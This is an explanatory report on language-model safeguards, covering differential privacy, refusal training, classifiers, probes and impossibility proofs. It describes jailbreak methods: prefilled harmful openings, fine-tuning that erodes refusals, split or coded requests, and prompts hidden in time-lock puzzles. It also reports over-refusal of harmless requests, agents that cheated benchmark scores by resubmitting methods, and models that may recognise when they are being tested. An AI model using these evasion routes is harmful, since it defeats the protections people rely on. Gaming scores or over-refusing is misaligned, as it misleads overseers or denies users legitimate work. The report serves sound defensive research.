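VaultGemma relies on differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can affect the finished model. Suppose that *D* and *D′* are two datasets that differ in a single example, *M* is the training procedure, and *S* is any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every *S*:

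Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Including the example can raise the probability of any result to at most e^ε times what it would otherwise be, plus a small extra probability δ. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) mean more privacy. To achieve this, the developer limits how far each example can push the model's weights at every training step, then adds random noise to hide each example's remaining influence.

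*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for an open-weight model with a billion parameters. If a model that never saw a certain passage had a one-in-a-million chance of completing a phone number in it, a model that did see the passage would have a chance of at most about 7.4 in a million, because e² is about 7.4. This limit holds for any attack, including ones that nobody has thought of yet, and no filter can offer that guarantee.

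The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (several hundred words), not to a person or a longer document. If the same phone number appears in *k* sequences, the limit for all of them together is e^(*k*ε) instead of e^ε. With seven copies, the factor rises from 7.4 to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The one-in-a-million chance could then become a certainty without breaking the guarantee, although the real risk may be far lower.

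Differential privacy hides what is peculiar to one example and keeps what many examples share. It therefore suits a private detail that appears once, but does little about a rumour on a hundred websites or weapons knowledge that runs through many textbooks. Better engineering can't entirely remove this limit, because a model has to learn from repetition to learn anything. VaultGemma's level of privacy also gives no useful guarantee against 250 poisoned documents, since ε would have to be multiplied by at least 250. A developer could instead protect everything about one person as a single unit, but would first have to find it all, which is hard in text from the open web.

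Google found no memorisation when it tested VaultGemma. The team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million randomly sampled training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Every earlier Gemma model in the comparison repeated some passages, while VaultGemma repeated none, even approximately. But a random sample is a poor way to look for rare failures, and Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably misses the passages the model is most likely to have memorised.

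Some developers apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a model, which takes much less compute than applying it in pretraining. Sinha and colleagues warn that this protects only the fine-tuning data. Anything the model memorised in pretraining stays in the model, and calling the result "private" could mislead people.

### What privacy costs in accuracy

Google averaged each update to VaultGemma over about 518,000 sequences to keep the noise from drowning out what the model should learn. VaultGemma still did much worse than an ordinary model of the same size, and about as well overall as GPT-2, which was then about six years old.

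| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters, no differential privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E: easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag: everyday situations | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA: social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA: factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap to Gemma 3 probably comes from that model's newer design and training methods, but the gap also varied by task. VaultGemma lost little on social situations, where a model can learn similar lessons from many examples, and most on trivia, where an answer may appear in only a few places in the training data.

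Language models often make something up when they haven't learned a fact, instead of saying so. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data, then asked it to write articles on the same topics. On AI topics, an automated checker judged 37.7% of its claims correct without differential privacy, 33.8% with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with an ε of 8. The last figure is slightly below the 32.9% the model scored before fine-tuning. Differences on science topics were smaller, and the checker often disagreed with human judges about which claims the articles supported, but the human judges also found more unsupported claims with differential privacy.

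Ramesh and colleagues then varied how often a fact appeared in the training data. With differential privacy, the model learned a fact only after it had appeared several times. With stricter privacy settings, it failed to learn facts even when they appeared much more often in their tests. A hospital that trained a model this way on patient records would protect a detail that appears in one patient's notes, but the model would probably also miss a rare side effect that doctors recorded only once or twice.

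## Training a model to refuse

Filtering removes only some dangerous knowledge, so developers also train models to decline harmful requests. This refusal training makes some replies more likely and others less likely. Its strength depends on which replies it affects and how much it changes their probabilities.

### How training changes the probabilities

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, based on the request and the reply so far. The probability of a whole reply *y* to a request *x* is the product of these steps:

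P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect harmful requests and pair each with a good refusal. Training then adjusts the weights to make each token of the refusal more likely. Since the probabilities at each step add up to one, other tokens become less likely, including those that would start a harmful answer.

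Preference training uses ratings from people or other models instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings, then adjust the first model so that answers with high predicted ratings become more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a reward model. It takes a preferred reply *r*, such as a refusal, and a rejected reply *h*, and increases this quantity:

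log [P(*r* | *x*) / P₀(*r* | *x*)] − log [P(*h* | *x*) / P₀(*h* | *x*)]

P₀ is the model before this training, so DPO rewards the model for favouring the refusal over the harmful reply more than P₀ does.

Ratings are an imperfect guide to good behaviour. Bengio and colleagues note that models trained on human approval sometimes flatter users. Siddiqui and colleagues add that a reward model may misjudge situations unlike those in its training examples.

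Some developers also train models to reason about a written policy before answering, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. The model learns from examples that find the relevant rule, apply it to the request and then decide. If *z* is the reasoning, the probability of a reply becomes a sum over all the reasoning that could lead to it:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*z* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *z*)

Training can therefore improve the reasoning itself, and also make the reply more likely to follow from it.

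### Why training mostly affects the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and Gemma models before and after safety training. Both versions of each model were given the same harmful answers, and the difference between their probabilities was measured at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

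Refusal training is weak if it changes only the start of a harmful answer. In an extreme case, training would cut the probability of the answer's first token to 0, but the rest of the answer would still have a probability of 1 once that token was in place. The whole answer would then have a probability of 0, so the model would look safe in an ordinary test. But anyone who got the model past the first token would get the rest.

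Even without safety training, a model tends to finish a refusal once it has started one. When Qi and colleagues started the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama 2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma's.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* why both supervised fine-tuning and DPO tend to have this effect. A model learns little from a token that it already predicts with confidence, and after a few words of refusal the rest is fairly predictable. They prove that if the base model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the training signal through that token's probabilities is at most *C*√(2ε) when training starts, for some constant *C* (about 0.14*C* when ε is 0.01).

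Real refusals are less predictable than this. Lyu and colleagues found that probabilities rose sharply after the opening words, but they count a probability of around 0.5 as high for ordinary prose. When ε is 0.5, the limit is *C* itself, which is too loose to rule anything out. The proof therefore supports a plausible explanation but doesn't show that safety training has to be shallow.

According to Qi and colleagues, RLHF also gives a model little chance to learn how to recover from a bad start once nearly all its replies to harmful requests begin with a refusal, because the model gets ratings only for replies it writes itself.

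### Attempts to make refusal deeper

Researchers test for this weakness by writing the start of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. Anyone running an open-weight model can do the same, and some companies have allowed it through their APIs. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat produced a harmful continuation in 42% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57% when given the first forty.

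One remedy is to train the model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. Researchers did this with 256 harmful requests, along with ordinary questions to preserve the model's usefulness. The share of harmful replies fell to between 3% and 5% when the model was given a harmful opening of up to forty tokens to continue. Against an automated attack that adds an optimised string to the request, it fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's score in a general test of answer quality fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

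*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) later found that Qi and colleagues' remedy weakens with longer openings. Given the first 500 tokens of harmful answers, Gemma 2 9B almost never refused to continue. With the remedy, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the test set. This was a real improvement, but far below what the results with short openings had suggested. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model in 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens.

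Zhang and colleagues' defence interrupts the reply at regular intervals to insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. This often makes the model refuse to continue. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate above 95%, even after 500 tokens. However, the defence runs outside the weights, so someone running a downloaded model could leave it out.

Changing the training itself can also help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested preference training in stages and found that it suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard DPO. The effect was still strong between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded.

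*ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the early decision but replaces the stock refusal phrase with an explicit assessment of the request. The training changed probabilities most around the point where the model states its decision. The method removes the dependence on a few opening words, but safety still depends on a small part of the output, so an attacker may only need to get the model to write a wrong assessment.

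### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal

Companies often fine-tune a model for their own purposes, such as answering customers' questions. This can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the new training examples contain nothing harmful.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*. They fine-tuned 13 open-weight models, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They sent the models harmful requests and used other models to judge the replies.

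The title needs qualifying, because the largest effects came from examples the team had altered to disrupt refusals. The altered examples still contained nothing harmful, but few companies would produce them by accident. For comparison, the team also fine-tuned models on unaltered Alpaca examples. The table gives the share of safe replies to HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After unaltered examples | After altered examples |
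|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 99% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 77% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 79% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 62% | 42% |
| Qwen2 7B | 90% | 68% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95% | 68% | 58% |

Unaltered examples lowered the score by 7 to 30 percentage points. The larger model lost more in each of the three families, although the models in some pairs also differ in version.

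The other three models were closed, so the team used their companies' fine-tuning services, this time with the full Alpaca set of about 52,000 examples. With altered examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell from 97% to 52%. Screening customers' data for harmful content is therefore not enough, and a company offering fine-tuning also needs to test the finished model. The attack requires fine-tuning access, since putting up to ten of the altered examples in a prompt had no effect.

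Other experiments did more damage with much less data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had complied with almost no harmful requests. After only 100 unaltered harmless examples, the rate of harmful replies rose to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. At least one of these models got its safety training from a research dataset, which may have made it more fragile than a commercial model. Removing the examples that seemed most likely to interfere with safety wouldn't have helped much, because random examples and those that seemed least likely to interfere did similar damage.

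The size of the effect also depends on the task, so a company can't assume that its fine-tuning is safe because someone else's was. Qi and colleagues found that training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4%, but training it on school maths raised the rate only to 3.3%. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), the same maths problems substantially weakened refusals in two other models, though less than harmful examples did.

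Developers can reduce the damage by limiting how far fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of a model's responses. When Qi and colleagues did this, the harmful rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4% after the summarising task, and 4.6% instead of 88.9% after training on 100 harmful examples. The limit usually reduced task performance only slightly, but Llama's maths score after fine-tuning was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. A company can impose this limit on customers who use its fine-tuning service, but not on people who download the weights and deliberately remove the safeguards.

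### Refusing too much

A model learns to refuse from a limited number of examples and has to generalize to new requests. It may learn to react to alarming words instead of harmful aims and refuse, for example, to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Making a model refuse more often tends to block more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones, just as a stricter threshold does in a filter.

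Zhang and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B refused 14% of the questions in XSTest, which sound dangerous but are harmless. It refused at most 1.5% of questions on ordinary tests of maths, programming and general knowledge. An average over everyday use would therefore hide most of the problem, which affects people whose normal work involves alarming words, such as nurses and security researchers.

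Refusals of harmful and harmless requests don't always rise together. Qi and colleagues' remedy greatly increased refusals after a harmful opening, while refusals of harmless questions on XSTest fell slightly, to 12.8%. Asking the model to judge whether its own reply was harmful worked better against harmful openings, with refusal rates of 95% to 99%, but refusals on XSTest rose to 20.6%. These figures are for Gemma 2, a 2024 model, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't measure how often today's leading models refuse harmless questions.

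Developers can soften the trade-off by training models to give safe partial answers, sometimes called safe completions. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products produce a poisonous gas when mixed. A refusal would leave a worried parent without safety advice, but a full answer could help a poisoner. A partial answer could say which products to keep apart and what to do after an accident, but leave out quantities and methods. Developers can train for this by rating the harm and usefulness of the reply instead of judging only whether the request looks harmful. Guo, Xu and colleagues note that recent methods have moved in this direction by training models to explain more and suggest alternatives, particularly on sensitive subjects such as self-harm.

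This approach suits questions that most people ask for good reasons, because the model doesn't have to guess the user's intentions. It still has to judge which details are dangerous, and an attacker may collect harmless-looking pieces over many conversations. Refusing outright is safer when even a partial answer would help an attacker.

### How far training can improve behaviour

Refusal training can still have some effect despite its weaknesses. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study linked to Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including complying with jailbreaks, following planted instructions, deception and flattery.

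For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed methods and tested them on a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions. A separate program rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

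The best-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours also improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to most tests in longer conversations. The researchers excluded 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating, most of which involved agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

"Mitigated" here means reduced, not eliminated. The study measures how far a method closes the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score, so raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. In two follow-up comparisons on flattery, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The jailbreak benchmarks used three known types of attack, so they have the same weakness as other static tests.

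The method also worked on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After training on these examples, the early version scored 65% in a behavioural audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the released model. This suggests that a small amount of well-chosen data can substantially reduce failures that developers already know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner didn't test whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

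Some of the gains may also come from models recognising that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI gave this warning in 2025 about their own study, in which training reduced covert behaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected methods that made their larger models more likely to recognise a test, but a model may already have been able to do so before training.

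Gains on benchmarks for known failures don't guarantee that a more capable model will behave reliably in use. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that some failures have no benchmark because they were minor in weaker models, but these failures could become dangerous in stronger ones.

### What refusal training leaves in the weights

Refusal training reliably changes how a model responds to direct harmful requests like those it was trained on, but it mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place. In Siddiqui and colleagues' terms, training on demonstrations and preferences is mainly suppression rather than removal.

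A model's ability to recognise harm also seems to survive when it fails to refuse. Guo, Chen and colleagues traced how signals for refusing and complying developed through a model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the refusal signal still grew, but the compliance signal grew earlier and became stronger. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models that process sound likewise suppressed refusals but left the detection of harm intact.

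This makes the damage easier to repair. In Guo, Chen and colleagues' experiments, a few safety examples restored refusals, and starting the reply with a refusal phrase halved the rate of harmful replies without further training. Developers can also read the surviving signal directly. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at inserted turn markers, and it separated harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy. The test did not include attackers trying to fool the classifier.

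The harmful replies also remain possible, although training can make them very unlikely. If a behaviour has any probability above zero, some prompt may still elicit it, under conditions that a later section sets out. A developer who uses only refusal training therefore depends on attackers not finding such a prompt.

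## Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

Because refusal training can fail, many developers also screen inputs and outputs with a classifier. An attacker then has to get a harmful answer from the model and keep the classifier from detecting it. The developer can improve the classifier without retraining the main model.

### How a request passes through the checks

When a student asks a chatbot why a certain pesticide is poisonous, an input classifier can score the question for harm before the model writes anything. If the score is above a threshold, the system refuses or hands the question to a less capable model. Otherwise the main model starts its answer.

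The checks continue while the model writes. Chatbots usually show an answer as they produce it, so a classifier that checked only the finished answer would act too late. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), a study by Anthropic, describes a classifier trained to predict after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as the prediction crosses a threshold, but the user may already have read part of it.

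Running a strong classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, so newer systems start with a lighter one and send only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such a system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first classifier escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The student's question might well be among the 5.5%, but the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. The first classifier can therefore be oversensitive without annoying many users. If it misses a harmful exchange, though, the stronger classifier never scores it.

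Faults in the surrounding software can undo the protection that classifiers provide. During testing by Sharma and colleagues, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The team then discovered a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### Training from written rules

Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a plain-language list of the categories of content the system should allow and block. The list for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each category. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them and combine them with known jailbreaks, and the developer fine-tunes a classifier on the results. To cover a new danger, the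 developer changes the list and repeats the process.

The 2025 study's findings of strong security and small practical drawbacks come from different systems, though people often quote them together. Sharma and colleagues tested security by inviting 405 people to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 183 took an active part, with up to $15,000 on offer for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over an estimated 3,000-plus hours, participants submitted 113 reports, none of which showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical as a product.

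The low overheads were measured on a later system that covered only chemical weapons. It increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was a net 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.55 points. When the team applied the same improved method to all four kinds of weapon, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic. In an automated test, the chemical-weapons system blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone, but no human red-teamers attacked it in the study.

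Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the red-teamers' queries to measure what each part of the prototype contributed. The attack success rate was 14% with refusal training alone, 2% when an input classifier was added, and 0.5% when an output classifier was added as well. The 14% rate was low partly because many participants had reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless. Others wrote prompts that produced very long answers, which earned points from the automated grader but were not very useful.

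The best participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success helps little when making a weapon takes many steps. If someone has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, for instance, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The argument is weaker for someone who is stuck on one step and can find the rest elsewhere.

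### Checking the answer together with the question

The first system scored the input and the output separately, which left it vulnerable. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that split a request into pieces scattered through a longer harmless text, and others that made the model answer in code words. An answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless when a classifier scores it without the question, where the phrase stands for a dangerous chemical.

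Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of the question. It used 50% more computing power than the team's rebuilt version of the older design because a larger model had to check every output. The two-stage cascade reduced the computing power needed, and a different kind of classifier then reduced it much further.

### Probes that read the model's internal activations

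As a model processes each token, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to choose the next token and then discards. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. In a linear probe, the chance that an exchange is harmful is

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

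Probes add almost no computation because they reuse what the main model has already computed. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to screen an answer still in progress takes care, because each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences. If training treated every token alike, the probe would learn to flag ordinary openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores, and averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it.

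On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. The test used a fixed set of attacks, so attackers could not adapt to the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

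Google also uses probes in Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing designs performed poorly on inputs much longer than those they were trained on. New designs helped with length, but the probes also needed varied training data to work across long conversations and deliberate attacks. As at Anthropic, pairing a probe with a language model that checks the text gave the best accuracy for the cost.

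Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* claims that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can't easily control a model's internal activations. That may be true of attackers who don't know about the probe, but attackers who targeted such detectors directly evaded them in earlier research cited by *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026).

### How much safer the 2026 system is

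Cunningham and colleagues had human red-teamers test four designs with eight forbidden questions. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, older design = 100 |
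|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier appears to halve the rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are too small to establish this. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about 4.2 vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities turned up independently, the chance of finding two or fewer would be

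e^−4.2 × (1 + 4.2 + 4.2²/2) ≈ 0.21

Even if the exchange classifier were no better than the older design, it would produce a result this good about one time in five. The real uncertainty is larger, because the older design's rate is also an estimate and one persistent person may send thousands of related queries.

Pooling the three newer designs gives better evidence. They had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with the 18 to 19 expected at the older rate. Even allowing for uncertainty in the older rate, chance would produce such a gap about one time in 20. However, the designs protected different models, and for the last two the team replaced half the questions and changed the rewards. It also gave participants sample questions with marking schemes, which should have made the attackers more effective.

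In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, no attack on the final design got the model to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The one high-risk vulnerability they found got answers to at least six of the eight questions, so it might still count as universal by that definition.

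A bug bounty can also miss attacks that other people find. No participant in the bounty programme got answers to all eight questions from a model protected by the two-stage cascade, which the conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents as production-grade. But according to a footnote in the full paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. Similarly, the 2025 paper on the first-generation classifiers reported no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic has since acknowledged that participants in a bug bounty found one.

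The compute savings are much clearer than the security gains. Anthropic estimates that the final design would add only about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Its claim of an 87% drop in refusals is less convincing, because Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 points from the 2025 chemical-weapons classifier. The drop is only about a third when compared with the rebuilt older design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

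### Thresholds and rare harms

Developers who measure a refusal rate on unrealistic requests can underestimate how often real users' harmless requests will be refused. Tehabsim and colleagues tested several detectors, including linear probes, that use the internal signals of four older open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set each threshold so that the detector would flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated public dataset. At those thresholds, the linear probes flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from real users.

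After the thresholds were reset using real users' prompts to allow only 1% false positives, the probes caught between 19% and 42% of attacks, averaged over 12 known types, even though none of the attacks had been adapted to the detectors. Small changes in the threshold sometimes had large effects. One detector caught 11% of a particular type of attack at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at a rate of 7.6%.

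Retraining a detector on attacks it misses can make it worse at detecting others. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of one missed attack to a detector's reference data, its detection rate for that attack on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average rate for the other 11 attack types fell from 79% to 73%. On another model, the same change worsened detection of every attack type.

These figures probably understate what a large company can achieve. The probes in this test had only 1,600 training examples and read one layer of the model, while Cunningham and colleagues got their best results by reading every layer. But the test shows why a buyer or regulator should ask for false-positive rates on real traffic and the detection rate for each type of attack.

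Even an excellent classifier flags mostly harmless exchanges when harm is rare. Take an invented example in which a service handles one billion exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and flags 0.05% of all exchanges:

- The system flags 500,000 exchanges.
- Of these, 990 are harmful, or about 0.2%.
- Ten harmful exchanges get through.

Catching 99.9% of harmful exchanges instead would stop nine more, but 99.8% of the flagged exchanges would still be harmless. For half of them to be harmful, the system could flag only about 2,000 exchanges, some 250 times fewer. Wrongly withholding a single answer may be acceptable, but a flag this unreliable is poor grounds for closing an account without further review. The ten missed exchanges are also unlikely to be a random sample of the harmful ones, because the most skilled attackers are the hardest to catch.

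The same arithmetic applies to checks that run after the model answers. BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for harm after replying. On Claude Fable 5, this system finds 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a billion harmless conversations would produce ten million false alarms. Anthropic uses the flags only to select conversations for further investigation, not to block anything. Because the 78% is measured against the other classifier's flags, it doesn't measure how much harm both systems miss.

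### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A developer can make a classifier harder to beat by setting it to also block requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. Without this margin, an attacker may get a dangerous request past the threshold by making it look slightly safer. The margin means that the same trick may unlock only material that is unlikely to help anyone do harm.

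Anthropic made the margin for Claude Fable 5 wider than for any of its earlier models. It says the jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026, including one found by Amazon researchers that led to the model's temporary suspension, reached only the margin or borderline requests. As evidence, it points out that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

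When a classifier blocks harmless queries as a safety margin, it mainly affects people whose work resembles dangerous work. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model's safeguards blocked almost all biology queries at launch, including questions about lab results and symptoms, and a less capable model answered them instead. Two months later, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, which reduced these substitutions by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

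A classifier can produce fewer false positives without becoming more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that new cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests than before. Part of the reduction comes from a change in the rules, which now let the model look for software vulnerabilities but still forbid it to write code that exploits them.

### Accuracy lost under jailbreaks

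Getting past a classifier can make the model's answers worse, because the model has to decode a disguised request or write in code while solving the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions on which guessing scores about 25%. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. Under the first, its answers were only slightly better than guesses, and a novice might not have been able to tell which were right.

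The loss depends on the attack, as the gap between 32.3% and 49% shows, so attackers can look for one that does less damage. It also depends on the model. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks and found much smaller losses in Anthropic's stronger models. They attribute part of the difference to decoding, because Claude Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't and so had a better chance of answering the questions written in them.

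The loss was also smaller when a task needed knowledge more than reasoning. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks removed 21.8% of the original accuracy on GPQA Diamond but only 12.0% on WMDP-Bio, which tests knowledge related to biological weapons. Performance may fall more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test with Opus 4.6 as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%.

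In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When Zhu and colleagues ran it against Anthropic's classifiers, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy. They advise developers not to rely on such losses of accuracy when arguing that a leading model is safe to release.

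## What the impossibility theorems prove

Attackers have beaten many classifiers in tests, but a test can't show whether a better classifier would fail too. Researchers have tried to answer that question with proofs. The proofs reach similar-sounding conclusions, roughly that no safeguard can be complete, but they start from different assumptions. A developer can often avoid a theorem's conclusion by building a system that doesn't meet one of its assumptions.

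### Prompts that a fast filter cannot read

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no fast filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The result applies to filters with black-box access, which the developer trains by querying the model and observing its answers, and which never see the model's weights or activations. The filter must run much faster than the model and accept nearly all innocent prompts. There must also be a great many possible innocent prompts, as there are in ordinary conversation.

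The proof hides the harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers. In the standard version, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*. The solver has to take a number *r* and square it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*:

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

The solver must do the squarings one after another. The maker, who knows the primes, can replace the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). For example, if the primes are 7 and 11, *n* is 77 and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is 60. If *r* is 2 and *t* is 10, the solver squares ten times and reaches 16. The maker divides 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴, which is also 16. Real puzzles use far larger primes and many more squarings.

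The attack on the filter has four steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only the puzzle's solution unlocks it. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A language model that writes innocent prompts normally uses random bits to choose its words. The attacker gives it these bits instead, and it writes an ordinary-looking prompt whose word choices encode them.
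3. The target model works out the bits from the word choices, solves the puzzle and decrypts the request.
4. The target model carries out the request.

The filter can't solve the puzzle in the time available, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. The argument depends on the unproven assumption that nobody can solve the puzzle quickly without knowing the primes.

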